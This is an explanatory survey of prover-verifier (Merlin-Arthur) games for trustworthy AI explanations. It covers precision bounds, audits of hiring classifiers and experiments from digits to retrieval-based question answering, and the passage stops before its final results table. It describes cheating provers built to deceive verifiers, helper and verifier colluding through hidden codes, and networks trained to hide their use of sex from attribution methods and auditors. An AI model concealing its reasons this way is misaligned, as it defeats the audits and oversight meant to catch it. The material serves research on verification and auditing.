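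A researcher doesn't need to find the best verifier, because any trained verifier fails against a perfect cheating prover at a rate of at least ε. Finding a perfect cheating prover is harder. A program can try every option for a small table of data, such as the 3,432 ways to show seven of the 14 attributes in a census record, but a photograph has too many options to try them all.

The average precision over the whole dataset can be lower than 1 − ε, as a small invented dataset shows.

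### Fish and fruit

The dataset has 14 pictures in two classes:

- Class A has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six fruit.
- Class B has six pictures with one fruit each, all different, and one picture with six fish.

The six fish in the crowded picture are the same six that appear alone in class A, and likewise for the fruit. The helper sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and the verifier answers "A" to a fish and "B" to a fruit. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures and fails for the two crowded ones, a failure rate of 1/7. The picture with six fish, for example, belongs to class B but has no fruit to send.

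Each fish appears in two pictures, alone in class A and with the other fish in class B. Someone who knows only that a picture contains a particular fish can do no better than guess the class, so that fish has a precision of 0.5 and carries no information. The same is true of each fruit.

Theorem 2.7 still holds. Without the two crowded pictures, each fish occurs only in class A and has a precision of 1. But dropping this seventh of the pictures also removes half of the occurrences of every feature, including all the counterexamples. A person who sees a fish from a new picture cannot tell whether that picture is crowded.

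A lower failure rate doesn't solve the problem. With *n* fish and *n* fruit, the failure rate is 1/(*n* + 1), which can be arbitrarily small, as Wäldchen notes in *Interactive Classification 3*. With 99 of each, it is 1%, and every feature still has a precision of 0.5. A real dataset of restaurant reviews would come close to this if the good reviews were short and named one dish each, while a few long bad reviews named every dish on the menu.

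### Asymmetric feature correlation

To get a guarantee for the whole dataset, Wäldchen and colleagues use asymmetric feature correlation (κ) to measure how closely the data resemble the fish and fruit example. κ is large when a set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread across many inputs of the other.

Take a set of features *F* and one class, and keep only the inputs that contain something from *F*. For a feature *z* in the set:

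ratio(*z*) = (share of the other class's inputs that contain *z*) / (share of this class's inputs that contain *z*)

Let *F* be the six fish and let the class be A. Only one picture in class B contains any fish, and it contains all six, so the share in the numerator is 1. Six pictures in class A contain a fish, and one of them contains the particular fish being considered, so the share in the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6.

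The full definition takes the feature with the highest ratio in each of the class's remaining inputs and averages these ratios. It then takes this average for the worst class and the worst possible set *F*. For the fish and fruit, κ = 6.

Computing κ by trying every set of features is infeasible for a real dataset, but κ is at most the largest number of features in a single input. This limit depends on what the provers may send. If they may send only patches of a fixed size, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has at most 10,000 possible patches, so κ is at most 10,000. If they may send any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and κ can too. For example, suppose one class contains a single all-red picture of 20 pixels, and the other contains all 184,756 pictures with exactly ten red pixels. If the features are patterns of ten red pixels, κ is 184,756.

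For a prover that sends high-level concepts, *Neural Concept Verifier* gives the limit as the number of active concepts in an input. That is right if the prover sends one concept at a time, but if it sends five out of 20, each of the 15,504 possible combinations is a separate feature.

### Relative success rate

Theorem 2.7 also needs a perfect cheating prover, and a trained one will miss some chances to deceive. The relative success rate, written α, compares it with the helper. Take the features that the helper uses successfully for boats, and look only at pictures that contain at least one of them:

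α = (how often the cheat gets "boat" from island pictures) / (how often the helper gets "boat" from boat pictures)

If the cheat succeeds in 40% of those island pictures and the helper in 80% of those boat pictures, the result is a value of 0.5. α is the lower of this value and the one calculated with the classes swapped. The cheat only has to find the helper's kind of evidence, in the wrong class, about as often as the helper does.

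### Theorem 2.11: a bound for the whole dataset

With these two quantities, Wäldchen and colleagues prove:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε₁ − (κ/α) ε₂ / (1 − ε₁ + (κ/α) ε₂ / *B*)

- ε₁ is the completeness error, 1 − completeness.
- ε₂ is the soundness error, 1 − soundness.
- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
- κ and α multiply the soundness error. A crowded dataset raises it, and so does a weak cheat.

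Both error rates are the higher of the two classes' rates.

The proof first treats the helper's features as a group. At least a fraction 1 − ε₁ of the boat pictures contain a feature that the helper uses successfully for boats. Not much more than a fraction ε₂/α of the island pictures can contain one, or the cheat would succeed more often than it does. So as a group, these features are strong evidence of a boat. By definition, κ limits how much worse the individual features can be than the group. The bound also subtracts ε₁ for the inputs on which the helper failed, where its feature might be uninformative.

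Suppose that both error rates are 0.1 and the classes are equally common. With κ = 1 and α = 1:

1 − 0.1 − 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

This guarantees about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the class. With κ = 6 and nothing else changed:

1 − 0.1 − 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.5

The guarantee is now zero, although both measured error rates are the same. It would also be zero on a dataset with κ = 1 if the cheating prover had a sixth of the helpful prover's success rate.

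The lower the error rates, the worse κ or α can be before the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. The table gives the guaranteed precision when the classes are equally common, with the guaranteed information in brackets.

| Both error rates | κ/α = 1 | κ/α = 6 | κ/α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 (0.28 bits) | 0.50 (none) | below 0.5 (none) |
| 1% | 0.98 (0.86 bits) | 0.93 (0.64 bits) | 0.49 (none) |
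| 0.1% | 0.998 (0.98 bits) | 0.993 (0.94 bits) | 0.91 (0.56 bits) |

The upper bound of 10,000 on κ for patches of fixed size is of little use here. If κ were that large, even with perfect completeness and α = 1, a precision of 0.8 would require a soundness error of at most one in 40,000.

The formula can be improved only slightly without using some further fact about the data. For *n* fish and *n* fruit, it gives 1/2 − 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches the true precision of 0.5 as *n* grows.

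Unequal classes also weaken the guarantee, because the precision bound can be lower than the precision of evidence that carries no information. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, error rates of 0.1 with κ/α = 1 give a bound of 0.79, while uninformative evidence would have an average precision of 0.82 because most inputs share a class. *Neural Concept Verifier* extends the theory to many classes by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With 1,000 equally common classes, the answer to each question is almost always no, and the formula gives no guarantee unless average precision exceeds 0.999.

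### Two quantities nobody can measure

Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and α are both of constant order, meaning roughly that they stay within fixed limits as the data become more complex. The main objection is that nobody can generally check this. Estimating α, for instance, requires knowing which inputs contain one of the helper's features, and on complex data that takes the exhaustive search that α was meant to make unnecessary. *Neural Concept Verifier* acknowledges that neither quantity can in general be estimated from data, and it uses the theory to motivate its method without computing the bound.

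Constant order is also a weak assumption for a single dataset, because a constant of six is enough to remove the guarantee when the error rates are 10%. The bound requires κ/α to be small compared with 1/ε₂.

One reply to the concern about κ is that even if a dataset contains a bad set of features, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time. Wäldchen considers a helper and a verifier that collude to use the least informative evidence possible while keeping both error rates below set limits. Wäldchen proves that this problem is NP-hard, so under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no efficient method solves it for every dataset.

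The proof builds a dataset from a known hard problem, which is to pick *k* people from a network of friendships so that they have as many friendships among them as possible. Each person becomes an input of the wrong class, and each friendship becomes two inputs of the right class that share two features. One of these features occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The other also occurs in the inputs of the two friends, so its precision is 2/4. The limit on soundness errors restricts the colluders to features that together occur in the inputs of at most *k* people. To send as many uninformative features as possible, they must find the *k* people with the most friendships among them.

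If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient method can even guarantee coming within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the most deceptive choice, where *m* is the number of features. For 100 million features, that factor is 10, ignoring constants.

Wäldchen cautions that this hardness result offers limited protection. The worst possible evidence can be worse than the error rates suggest by a factor of order *m*, so evidence that falls short of it by a factor of *m*^(1/8) can still be very deceptive. The result also concerns only the worst case. Training a classifier is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet neural networks are routinely trained on real data. Hardness also doesn't protect against someone who builds the dataset, because that person can plant a bad set of features instead of searching for one.

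A second barrier is that the colluders have to learn their features from the training data, and those features also have to work on the test data, where researchers measure the error rates. This seems likely to rule out some intricate codes, but Wäldchen calls the analysis "highly speculative" in *Interactive Classification 3* and notes that nobody has verified it on a real-world dataset.

The reply to the concern about α is that the cheat need only be about as strong as the helper. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest using the same kind of algorithm for both, or giving the cheat more search steps. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a high α, because the same feature can be easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. *Interactive Classification 4* gives an extreme case in which every picture in one class has only *k* non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number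 *s*. Each of these pictures has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same *k* pixels among many other non-zero ones. The helper shows the *k* pixels for the first class and any *k* + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. The verifier checks the sum or the count and is always right.

The *k* pixels are useless as evidence because they occur equally in both classes. To exploit this, the cheat would have to search a full picture for *k* pixels that add up to *s*. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, whereas the helper only has to read off the nonzero pixels. An efficient cheat would therefore have an α near zero, even with the same architecture as the helper. This contrived case needs pixel values with many digits, because subset sum is easy for the small whole numbers in ordinary image files. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the surroundings of a feature to matter much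 less in real data.

For small tables, exhaustive search removes the assumption about α, leaving only the one about κ. In all other cases, both assumptions remain. The main direct evidence for them comes from tests on handwritten digits, where features are simple enough to count and measured precision stayed above the bound.

### An audit with the auditor's own cheating prover

Wäldchen and colleagues propose using the bound in audits of commercial classifiers, such as those that screen job applicants. A regulator could require these classifiers to have high completeness and soundness.

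1. The company's helpful prover selects a few features from each application, and the verifier decides on those features alone.
2. The auditor treats the company's past decisions as the right answers. Completeness is then perfect by definition, because the verifier made those decisions from the helper's features.
3. The auditor runs a separate cheating prover on the same applications and counts how often it reverses a decision.
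4. If it rarely succeeds, the helper's features must be informative about the decisions. The auditor then looks through them for sex, race and anything that correlates strongly with either.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 acceptances and 1,000 rejections, and the cheat reverses 2% of each. These are only samples, so the true rate could be higher. With *N* decisions of each kind, the paper's allowance for 95% confidence is √(ln 80 / (2*N*)), here 0.047, which raises the soundness error to 0.067. With κ/α = 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.94, or 0.66 bits. With κ/α = 6, it is 0.71, or 0.14 bits. A further allowance covers any difference between the audited applications and those the company sees later, and the auditor may not know how large that is.

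The audit depends on the auditor's cheating prover being as powerful as the company's helper. A company that wanted to hide its reasons could give its helper more resources than the auditor can give the cheating prover, which would make the verifier look sounder than it is. The auditor also has no way to check κ. Wäldchen considers a company that fixes how uninformative its evidence should be, then minimizes the soundness error to avoid detection. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, no efficient method can guarantee an error within a factor of about *m*^(1/4) of the lowest possible. This result has the same worst-case limits as the earlier one.

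An honest company could also fail the audit. Most applications contain some points for the candidate and some against, so a prover limited to showing one or two of them can often argue either way. Wäldchen and colleagues note that many tasks have no perfectly complete and sound strategy when the evidence must be short. A failed audit would show only that the company's displayed reasons have no guarantee, not that the company discriminates.

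After a system passes an audit, people must still judge whether the features it uses are acceptable. When Wäldchen and colleagues put marital status and family relationship back into their census records, the helper could avoid showing sex and still let the verifier pick out men with 71% completeness, mostly by showing family relationship. That attribute is informative about sex, so it correctly counts as good evidence under the theory. Whether a company may use it is a legal question. The features also need not be causes, since a feature can predict a decision well merely by correlating with whatever drives it.

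## Experiments with small networks and classifiers

The bound in Theorem 2.11 applies to any verifier with high completeness and soundness, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The most direct test is to train the same networks twice, once with both a helpful and a cheating prover and once with only the helpful one, and then try to deceive both verifiers.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

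Anil and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier on two small tasks. One was the erasure channel, using neural networks instead of the few parameters in the convergence theorems. The prover could choose from 16 tokens, 14 of which were blanks. The verifier, a network with one hidden layer, learned the sound rule after about 400 iterations.

The other task, FindThePlus, is closer to checking evidence. Each picture is a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one red or blue plus sign, three squares wide. The prover receives the whole grid and always argues that the plus is blue. It sends 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four small windows. The verifier answers using only what those windows show. After training, the prover pointed to the plus when it was blue. When the plus was red, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the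 verifier rejected it.

A verifier could reach high accuracy in training by detecting a pattern in the prover's messages that gives away its cheating. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each verifier and tested it against two stronger attacks. In one, they trained the prover further against the frozen verifier. In the other, they started from the prover's message for each input and adjusted the message itself with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the slope and curvature of the verifier's output. Either attack can remove such a pattern, and the frozen verifier can't learn to detect a new one.

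| Attack on the frozen verifier | True claims accepted, both verifiers | False claims rejected, trained with a cheat | False claims rejected, trained with a helper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, prover trained further | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, messages optimised | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, prover trained further | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, messages optimised | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

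Anil and colleagues label the columns for false claims "precision", which normally means the share of "yes" answers that are right. Their captions call the same numbers specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. They must have measured specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim gives some correct "yes" answers and so can't have zero precision. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its precision would be at least 0.5.

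The verifiers trained with only a helper accepted every false claim. In the erasure channel, this happens because a helper that always argues for the right answer can use any of the 14 blanks to mean "1", and a cheating prover needs only one such blank to succeed every time.

The near-perfect scores in the other column show what the training can achieve, but not how reliably. On FindThePlus, Anil and colleagues report the best of four runs. Because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, they also picked the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages. On the erasure channel, they trained until the verifier passed the test.

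They also warn that a verifier may accept false proofs that are hard to find. This risk seems small on FindThePlus, because the message only sets the horizontal and vertical positions of four windows, so the attacker searches over just eight numbers. Ordinary language allows far more possible messages, so a search could more easily miss a false proof.

### A code hidden in census records

In FindThePlus, a prover with a true claim has no incentive to hide its evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues gave the helper an incentive to hide evidence in their hiring experiment, where the verifier accepts men and rejects women. They used 19,564 census records for training and 9,826 for testing, with equal numbers of men and women.

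Both provers were optimisers. For each record, the helper looked for the single attribute that gave it the lowest loss:

helper's loss = *L*(helper) + β × (how much of the sex attribute it shows)

The cheat searched for the attribute that most raised *L*(cheat). Wäldchen and colleagues varied the weight γ on the cheat in the verifier's loss and the penalty β.

| γ | β | What the helper showed | Result |
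|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | the verifier discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | the verifier discriminates through a code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | the verifier discriminates openly |
| 0.67 | 10 | other attributes | completeness falls to 45% |

The cheating prover can make the code in the second row unreliable by showing education for women and working hours for men. The helpful prover must then either accept the penalty or lose accuracy.

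Wäldchen and colleagues describe 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination ceased, but their other figures suggest that it only became less complete. They selected verifiers with a soundness of at least 90%, so the cheat got a wrong answer for at most 10% of people. The cheat could have shown whatever the helper showed and had few attributes to search through, so the helper's evidence can hardly have produced more than 10% wrong answers either. This means that the verifier abstained on at least 45% of people and was right about at least 82% (45 in 55) of those it classified.

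This fits the theory, which rules out codes but allows real evidence. An ordinary network without access to the sex attribute still predicted it with 75% accuracy, mostly from education and working hours. Whether the verifier in the last row of the table discriminates in practice depends on how the company treats applicants when the verifier abstains.

The game prevented a form of concealment that works on several common explanation methods. These methods score how much each attribute mattered to a trained classifier's decision. For each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a network to predict sex while keeping the method's score for the sex attribute low. The networks reached over 98% accuracy, but the scores barely showed that they were using sex.

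### Measuring the code in handwritten digits

In the census experiment, a person can find the code by reading the list of attributes. Finding a code in pixels requires a measurement, which Wäldchen and colleagues made on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits.

A verifier that receives a few pixels can learn the class from the pixels themselves or from the fact that the helper chose them. The second source is the code. Wäldchen and colleagues define the cooperative information as a lower limit on how much comes from it:

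cooperative information = *H*(class | pixels) − [ *H*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1) ], or zero if this is negative

Here *H*(class | pixels) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows only that the picture contains those pixels, *e* is the verifier's error rate and *n* is the number of classes. The part in square brackets is the most uncertainty a verifier with that error rate can have left. If there are five equally common digits and the helper's pixels reveal nothing about which one the picture shows, the uncertainty is 2.3 bits. If the verifier still errs only 5% of the time, it has at most 0.4 bits left, so about 1.9 bits must have come from the helper's choice.

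The networks learned to tell the digits 1 to 5 apart, with ten runs in each setting. With only a helper, the error rate stayed low even when the helper could show very few pixels and those pixels carried little information, because the verifier was reading the code. When training included a cheating prover and soundness was above 95%, the cooperative information fell to zero. The error rate then rose when the helper could show only a few pixels, as it should if a few pixels don't reveal much about a digit.

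Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the bound in Theorem 2.11, using the MNIST digits 2 and 4 and then 6 and 9. MNIST is simple enough that small sets of pixels recur, so the researchers could count how often a feature appeared in each class. One feature the helper chose for a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all 4s, and one it chose for a 2 occurred in 16, all 2s. Measured precision stayed above the bound in every setup and was close to it for large masks.

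For very small masks, the bound dropped far below the measured precision, even when the features were good. The bound uses the worse of the two digits' completeness rates, and the verifier tended to have high completeness on one digit and low completeness on the other. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training the verifier to keep the two rates equal.

The bound was also loose when the helper was a neural network and the cheat was an optimiser. The network had to generalise from its training to new pictures, while the optimiser could run a new search on each test picture. This made the cheat stronger than the helper, so the bound understated the quality of the helper's features.

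Wäldchen and colleagues take these results as evidence that κ and α stay within reasonable limits, and say that other datasets need the same test. The evidence is fairly weak for small masks, because the bound is so low that precision could hardly fall below it. It is also fairly weak for large masks, because few pictures can share a given set of pixels, and a set that occurs in only one picture has a precision of 1 by definition.

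### Comparing selected words with human annotations

Reviews allow a different check, because people have marked the words they consider reasons. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of selected words that people marked with the share of marked words that the selector found. Perfect agreement scores 100.

In 2019, Chang and colleagues compared their game with Lei and colleagues' 2016 design, using the same kind of network for both. On Amazon reviews, their game had a higher F1 for books (43.6 against 29.5) and electronics (46.4 against 31.3). When selecting about a tenth of each beer review, it scored higher on appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much lower on aroma (40.1 against 57.3).

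Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure on aroma. Annotators often marked both praise and criticism as reasons for the aroma rating, but the helper selects evidence for only one side. It must also select a tenth of the text, so when it runs out of suitable words about aroma, it adds favourable words about something else.

Beer reviews give the cheating prover a different kind of material than the boat and island pictures do. One review, positive about the beer's appearance, praised "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The network in its cheating role picked out "really light body like water" from the same review, which is a real complaint, but about how the beer feels in the mouth. A verifier that learns to distrust whatever the cheating prover sends may therefore learn to distrust some good evidence.

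In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with a milder penalty. Their attacker acts as the cheating prover, and they train the verifier to give each class equal probability on the attacker's words, rather than to answer correctly or abstain.

Liu and colleagues began with a selector that picked roughly a tenth of each beer review at random. A classifier trained on these excerpts reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues argue that the selection itself created a link between meaningless words and ratings. However, the classifier trained on excerpts did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training excerpts.

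Their attack on the ordinary two-player design is better evidence. An attacker trained alongside it often succeeded, which means the verifier relied on words that the attacker could also find in reviews of the opposite class. With the new penalty, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, so the verifier's soundness by the usual definition is only about 50%. This verifier can't abstain, so even one that guessed at random on the attacker's words would be wrong half the time.

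A short calculation shows how the milder penalty treats good and bad evidence. Let *p* be how often the helper shows a word in positive reviews and *q* how often the attacker shows it in negative ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the verifier's confidence that the word means "positive" settles at:

1 − *q* / (2(*p* + *q*))

For "delicious", with *p* = 30% and *q* = 5%, the confidence is 0.93, and it is 0.75 for a comma, which both sides can show in 90% of reviews. If the verifier trained towards the right class on the attacker's words, these would fall to 0.86 and 0.50. The milder penalty protects real evidence better but leaves the verifier with some trust in the comma. The helper still does better with "delicious" than with the comma, so it has a reason to give up the code.

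The penalty raised F1 in all nine beer comparisons, which covered three aspects and three selection lengths. The largest gain was on appearance, from 48.8 to 57.8 when a tenth of the text was selected. On aroma, where Chang and colleagues' method had failed, F1 rose from 63.7 to 66.6 at that length. The milder penalty may explain why this method worked on aroma, but the two groups' setups also differed in other ways. Because Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments, the consistency across datasets is more convincing than any one gain.

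### Concepts in place of pixels

Digits, census records and short reviews are small inputs. On photographs, the version of the game that selects pixels largely fails. *Neural Concept Verifier*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares it with a version in which the provers select concepts:

1. A pretrained model called CLIP, which measures how well a text fits an image, scores the photograph against 10,000 common words and phrases.
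2. Each prover sees all the scores and picks 32 of them.
3. The verifier sees only those 32 scores and either names a class or abstains.

CLIP stays fixed, so the game trains only the provers and the verifier. For computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, a different pretrained model separates each picture into objects and describes each one. The provers pick 12 of 64 entries.

The researchers tested both versions on five datasets. CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet-1k has 1.2 million larger ones in 1,000 classes. COCOLogic groups photographs into classes using logical rules about the objects in them. CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7 contain generated scenes in three and seven classes. The table lists completeness, then soundness, in per cent, with the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier (a ResNet) for comparison.

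| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Game with pixels | Game with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 15.3 / 96.31 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.0 | 35.1 / 99.65 | 67.0 / 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 42.6 / 97.70 | 75.4 / 97.87 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 97.6 / 99.88 | 97.9 / 100 |

When the evidence consisted of pixels, the verifier was hard to fool on photographs but rarely reached the right answer, even with the helper's evidence. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training three networks against one another when there are so many pixels to choose from. The pixel masks were also poor explanations because they often covered whole objects or irrelevant background.

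Some of the gap probably has other causes. The pixel provers did worst on ImageNet, where they could show only 2% of a photograph, compared with 3% of a CIFAR-100 picture and 9% of a generated scene. The concept verifier also benefits from what CLIP learned before the game began, and each concept score summarises the whole photograph, whereas a pixel describes a single point.

A fairer baseline for judging the game's effect on accuracy is the concept verifier's own accuracy before the provers joined, when it had access to all 10,000 scores. It was 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet-1k. The game lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and 10 points, respectively, but made the verifier's decisions rest on 32 scores. Training on ImageNet-1k took about 5 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to compute the scores, compared with 3 days for the pixel game.

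The researchers also trained the concept version with γ = 0, which removes the cheat from the verifier's training and changes nothing else. Completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet-1k and 51.8% on COCOLogic. Even a small weight on the cheat brought soundness back close to the levels in the table and hardly changed completeness. These figures are averages over three runs. Anil and colleagues had found that a verifier trained without a cheat can be accurate and still very easy to mislead, and these results extend that finding to real photographs.

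The soundness figures come from a weaker test than the one on FindThePlus. The cheating prover is a network trained alongside the verifier, and for each photograph it proposes only one of the more than 10⁹² possible selections of 32 concepts from 10,000. An attacker that ran a new search for each image, as L-BFGS did in Anil and colleagues' test, might find selections that this network misses. The paper therefore limits its soundness claim to the kind of cheating prover used in training.

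Concepts are easier to read than pixels, but they don't always look like reasons for a classification. For pictures of cowboy hats, the helper most often chose "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, it chose "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The helper may choose a concept that the photograph doesn't show, because the verifier sees the concept's score and a low score can also be evidence. The vocabulary includes some class names, such as "candle", which makes some explanations close to circular. The researchers picked these classes as clear examples and don't claim that the explanations for other ImageNet classes look as good.

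### Shortcuts already in the data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world. In the experiments with census records and digits, the cheating prover removed patterns that existed only in the helpful prover's choices. A pattern in the data itself can remain, because the cheating prover has few counterexamples to send. In the hiring experiment, for example, a family relationship entry such as "husband" or "wife" almost determines a person's sex. Completeness was 71% when the helpful prover could show family relationship and 45% when it could not.

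Liu and colleagues wanted to study the correlations that selection creates. The original beer reviews already contain many misleading correlations, so they used a version from which Lei and colleagues had removed these by hand. The experiments therefore didn't test shortcuts that are already in the data.

*Neural Concept Verifier* directly tests robustness to shortcuts. It uses a version of the CLEVR-Hans data in which the training pictures contain shortcuts, such as grey cubes that appear with one class, and the test pictures don't. The researchers added varying numbers of clean pictures, which lack the shortcut, to the training data and compared the game with an ordinary nonlinear classifier that used the same concepts. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures, followed in brackets by the drop from accuracy on pictures with the shortcut.

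| Clean training pictures | CLEVR-Hans3, classifier | CLEVR-Hans3, game | CLEVR-Hans7, classifier | CLEVR-Hans7, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.0 (3.7) | 94.2 (5.2) | 90.7 (7.4) | 92.2 (6.2) |
| 1% (105) | 94.8 (4.3) | 97.1 (2.3) | 92.7 (5.5) | 94.7 (3.5) |
| 5% (525) | 96.1 (2.3) | 98.9 (0.7) | 95.2 (3.1) | 96.2 (2.2) |
| 20% (2,100) | 98.1 (1.1) | 98.8 (0.6) | 97.0 (1.2) | 97.7 (0.9) |

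With no clean pictures, the game gave no consistent protection. It did slightly better than the classifier on seven classes and slightly worse on three, although the paper's text states that it had the highest test accuracy in every setting. With only 105 clean pictures, it was ahead by at least two points on both datasets.

This is the pattern to expect if the cheat needs counterexamples. When grey cubes appear in only one class, the cheat has no counterexample to show, and the verifier isn't penalized for relying on the cubes. A few clean pictures supply counterexamples, which the cheat can use repeatedly during training. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the game differs from the ordinary classifier both by adding a cheat and by showing the verifier only 12 entries. Either change could reduce the verifier's reliance on shortcuts. Training on the same data with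 a helper but no cheat would separate the two effects.

Even when a shortcut survives, the game may help a person notice it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of their bound for data that misrepresent the world. If the error rates are low and κ/α is small, most of the helper's features are either informative in the world or appear in the dataset with the wrong mix of classes. In the PASCAL VOC collection of photographs, for example, water is a strong sign of a boat. A helper that keeps showing water for boats would point a person to that flaw in the collection. The person still has to know that water without boats is common, because the data would not reveal it.

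## Experiments with language models that answer from documents

A language model that answers questions from documents can take a shortcut by ignoring the document and answering from what it memorised in earlier training. Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection for text relevant to the question and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from that text. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the generator should decline, but it often makes one up.

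In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained the language model that writes the answers as the verifier in a Merlin-Arthur game. A helpful prover hides text that distracts from the right answer, and a cheating prover hides text that keeps the model from giving a wrong one. The model reads what is left without knowing which prover hid the rest, and either answers or writes "Reject".

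### Provers that hide part of the text

Neither prover is a trained network. Both are search procedures that know the right answer and use the verifier's own probabilities. They rely on an attribution method called AtMan, which estimates how much each part of a text matters by blocking the model's attention to that part and measuring how the output changes. The parts can be sentences or tokens (words and pieces of words). For each question, the search runs as follows:

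1. Hide one part of the text, and record the probability that the verifier gives to the right answer and to "Reject". Restore that part and repeat with the next one.
2. The helper hides the 60% of parts whose removal left the right answer most probable.
3. The cheat hides the 60% of parts whose removal left wrong answers most probable.

Take an invented text of five sentences and the question "When did the bridge open?"

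| Sentence hidden | Right answer | "Reject" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Work on it began in 1924. | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| It is painted grey. | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The toll rose in 1990. | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Ships pass under it daily. | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The helper hides the sentences about 1924, the toll and the paint, so 1932 is the only date left. The cheat hides the sentences about the opening, the ships and the paint, which leaves 1924 and 1990. A verifier trained with this helper alone could learn to answer with whatever date is left, but that rule fails on the cheat's version.

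The search runs again on the current verifier at every training step, so the cheating prover adapts as the verifier changes. Both provers use the same search method, which should keep their strengths similar.

Testing one sentence at a time keeps the search short but misses combinations. There are 125,970 ways to hide 12 sentences of a 20-sentence text, and each prover chooses one after 20 trials. If two sentences give the opening date, hiding either one alone changes little, so the cheating prover may leave both in place, and the helpful prover may hide both because each seems unnecessary.

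### A loss that rewards hedging

The verifier trains on three versions of each text: the full text, the helper's and the cheat's. Its loss is a weighted sum:

*L* = 0.25 × *L*(full text) + 0.5 × *L*(helper) + 0.25 × *L*(cheat)

The full-text and helper terms are the negative log of the probability of the right answer. Let *p* be the probability of the right answer on the cheat's text and *r* the probability of "Reject". Then:

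*L*(cheat) = −½ log *p* − ½ log *r* = −½ log(*pr*)

Since *p* + *r* can't exceed 1, the product *pr* is largest when both are one half. This term is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.69, and a verifier reaches that minimum only by splitting its probability evenly between answering correctly and rejecting. Wäldchen and colleagues' loss for the cheat is, in effect, −log(*p* + *r*), which is zero for any split that gives wrong answers no probability.

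Because of this difference, a less reliable verifier can have a lower loss on this term. A verifier that rejects with probability 0.99 and gives the right answer with probability 0.01 has a loss of 2.31. One that rejects with probability 0.25, gives the right answer with probability 0.25, and gives wrong answers with probability 0.5 has a loss of 1.39.

Deiseroth and colleagues chose this loss to prevent excessive rejection. The cheat sometimes fails to hide the evidence, and a verifier trained to reject all of the cheat's texts would learn to reject whenever part of a text was missing. With their loss, a text that is equally likely to have come from any of the three sources trains the verifier towards the right answer with weight 0.875 and towards "Reject" with weight 0.125, so the verifier should answer.

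The loss can also teach the verifier to abstain when the evidence really is gone. Suppose that four dates then seem equally likely. The verifier minimizes the cheat's term by giving "Reject" a probability of one half and each date one eighth. "Reject" is now the most probable output, so a system that always picks the most probable output will abstain. A system that instead samples from these probabilities, as chat systems often do, will give a wrong date three times in eight. The paper defines the verifier's output as its most probable answer, so the paper's soundness figures don't cover this risk.

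### Results on three sets of questions

Deiseroth and colleagues trained three models that are small by current standards: Llama-3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. They used three collections of questions. SQuAD2.0 has questions about single passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one place, and every question has an answer in the text. TriviaQA has quiz questions with less reliable texts, and the version they used includes some unanswerable questions.

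For comparison, the researchers gave each model ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on only the full texts and right answers. Every model, trained or not, had the same written instruction to answer "Reject" if the text didn't contain the answer.

The table gives percentages before training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after training with both provers, in that order. Completeness and soundness cover only the questions that the model answered correctly when given the full text.

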